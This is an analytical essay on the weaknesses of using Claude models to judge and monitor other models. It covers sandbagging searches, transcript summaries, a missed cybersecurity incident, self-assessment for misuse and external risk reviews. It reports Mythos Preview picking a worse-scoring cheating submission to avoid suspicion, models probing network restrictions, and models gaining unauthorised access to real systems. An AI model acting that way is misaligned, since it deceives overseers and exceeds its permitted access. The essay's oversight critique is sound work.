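Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.6 look for *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test of dangerous capabilities. Sonnet scored 1,000 transcripts from 0 to 10, and a researcher read the 20 with a sandbagging score above 1 or a general concern score above 3. One showed behaviour related to sandbagging. In that transcript, Mythos Preview had found the correct answers to a task, considered several submissions based on cheating, and chose one with a worse score because a nearly perfect score would look suspicious.

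The low thresholds are sensible because they send doubtful cases to a person. But this review can't show how many cases Sonnet missed among the other 980 or so. Reading a random 100 of those would give an estimate. If none showed sandbagging, the evaluator could be about 95% confident that the rate was below 3%, which still allows up to 29 missed cases.

To review behaviour during training, tools built on Opus 4.6 summarised several hundred thousand transcripts and then rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Opus 4.6 was therefore both narrator and judge, and a rating could not reflect an important action that the summary left out. The review found that the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes, usually without success. Measuring how often the summaries left out such actions would show how much higher the true figure might be.

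Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that missed an incident. During cybersecurity evaluations, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed some. Anthropic discovered the gap while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident among the missing transcripts.

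Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding the four known incidents is a useful check on the judge, but the sample is very small. A search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The known incidents may also be easier to find than unknown ones. Anthropic could test the search more thoroughly by adding a few hundred invented incidents to the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

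### Self-assessment of conversations for misuse

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude assesses a conversation it has just taken part in, whereas the judges in the examples so far read a transcript afterwards. After each response, a short added instruction prompts Claude to assess the conversation's safety. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence explanation.

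Self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The reference labels came from that classifier, which is also a model, so the 78% measures agreement between the two and does not account for harmful conversations that both missed.

A 1% false-positive rate can also produce many false alarms. If the stronger classifier would flag 1,000 of a million conversations, self-assessment would flag 780 of those, plus 1% of the other 999,000, or 9,990. Only about 7% of its flags would match the classifier's. Some of the rest might be correct, but people couldn't read every flagged conversation with equal care, so the priority score matters a great deal.

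Zhang and colleagues give three arguments for the method. One is that the model assessing the conversation also took part in it, so it has the context. Another is that the method takes little extra computing, because the model has already processed the conversation and needs to write only a short assessment. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), the method adds less than 2% to the computing needed, while a separate safety model can use almost a quarter of a system's computing power.

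The third argument is that the assessments improve as the models do. In a test of four model sizes, the smallest detected about 16% of harmful conversations and the largest detected 96%, again at a 1% false-positive rate, 凤凰网 reports. The method also works on kinds of misuse missing from its training data. When the researchers left out all examples of financial fraud, the model still detected at least 80% of fraud cases.

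This is strong evidence that larger models come closer to the reference verdicts, but weaker evidence that they come closer to the truth. Claude learned the task from assessments by Claude Mythos Preview, and part of its later training rewarded it for giving priority scores close to Mythos Preview's. If the reference verdicts share Mythos Preview's blind spots, a larger model could score better by reproducing them.

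O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the assessor is not independent. The same model answers the request and then judges the exchange, with the same conversation as context. If it misunderstood the request when answering, it may misunderstand it again when judging. O'Shei calls this a circular dependency and adds that companies relying only on a provider's self-assessment have no independent verification.

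The objection is sound, but it applies mainly when self-assessment replaces other checks. Anthropic uses it in addition to them, and Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. A monitor that shares errors with the model it monitors can still be useful in this role, as long as the other checks remain in place. O’Shei also expects providers to keep both kinds of check.

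It is less clear how much the context helps, because the comparison with the stronger classifier changes both the model and the context. To separate the two effects, Anthropic could also have Fable 5 assess transcripts of the same conversations in a new context. Models tend to overrate their own code when they review it in the conversation where they wrote it. It is unclear whether something similar happens here, because the assessment concerns the user's request more than the quality of the reply.

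### Graders and testers from outside

Developers sometimes bring in another company's model or staff. Anthropic used GPT-5 as a second grader in its test of political even-handedness, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models.

When two developers assess each other's models, neither is the only one to assess its own, but their results aren't necessarily comparable. If Anthropic's judge scores an OpenAI model and a Claude model, any family bias favours Claude, and with an OpenAI judge it would favour the OpenAI model. As with self-bias, using a third developer's model as a judge would help separate the two biases.

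OpenAI's guidance on third-party evaluations contains a rule that is close to identical measurement. An evaluator who claims that one system outperforms another under a shared setup should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and give both systems the same tools or a fixed set of standard tools chosen in advance. If each system has a setup optimised for it, the evaluator should label the comparison as such. But the rule is meant for the systems being compared and covers a judge model only as part of the scoring method, so an evaluator could follow it without testing the judge on the same tasks.

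Outside checks are also valuable because a developer's evaluations influence its later models. When an evaluation flags a harmful output, Anthropic may update the reward models used in training. This is a sensible way to fix problems, but it can also train a new model to satisfy the judge's particular standards. If the same judge then evaluates the new model, the evaluation is circular in the way Dietz and colleagues describe in search engines.

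### From test results to a verdict on risk

One claim in the misalignment argument of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, given the alignment assessment. Assessments like the one for Mythos Preview depend heavily on Claude judges, so an error the judges share with the tested model could weaken this claim. Anthropic also relies on other evidence, including its experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to produce misalignment.

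The report includes about two pages in which Claude reviews the risk assessment. The weight this review deserves depends on what it contains. Claude's agreement would be very weak evidence of safety, because a dangerous model would probably agree too. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and a safe model would endorse the assessment 95% of the time and a dangerous one 90% of the time. An endorsement then lowers the chance of danger only to about 4.7%.

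A specific criticism can be much more useful, because people can check it without trusting the model. Before publishing the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft and access to internal discussions about it. Mythos Preview wrote that the assessment was mostly accurate, but that no evaluation tested for training-gaming, in which a model behaves well in training for strategic reasons. Anyone with the list of evaluations can check whether such a test was missing.

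METR provided an outside review of the same part of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions during the publication process. They expect the terms of future reviews to differ.

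The reviewers don't share Claude's training, so their judgement is more independent than Claude's. But they worked from Anthropic's account, so they could find gaps in the argument more easily than evidence the account left out. The fourth cybersecurity incident shows why access to the underlying transcripts matters. For an earlier pilot report, on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic similarly published reviews by METR and by an internal stress-testing team, and gave both of them the text it redacted from the public version.

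People make the final decision, and their judgement also needs checking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much can depend on that judgement. The model's benchmark scores had roughly reached the level at which Anthropic could no longer easily rule out that it could automate an entry-level researcher's work. Anthropic then relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None believed that the model could fully automate such a job with current or near-future tools, though some thought that sufficiently powerful tools might already bring it close.

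The employees knew the work well, but they also worked for the company whose model they were assessing. Anthropic acknowledged that confidently ruling out this level of capability was "becoming increasingly difficult". It responded by preparing a separate report on the risk of sabotage, as it had promised for all models more capable than Opus 4.5, so that compliance with its safety policy would not depend on such a subjective assessment.

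Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes a similar criticism of the November 2026 card. He writes that Anthropic gathers a lot of data, but its verdicts on risk are "ultimately a function of vibes". He thinks most of the resulting decisions are good, and agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not reach the second threshold for biological risk. But he disputes Anthropic's decision on the threshold for automated AI research, citing METR's estimate that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic about 1.9-fold, and possibly threefold.

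Mowshowitz asks what higher result on biological risk would have triggered the threshold. Before running a test, a developer could answer this by publishing the result that would change its decision. Developers would still need to do this if they had better judges, because even an accurate score can support either decision if nobody has said in advance what it would mean.
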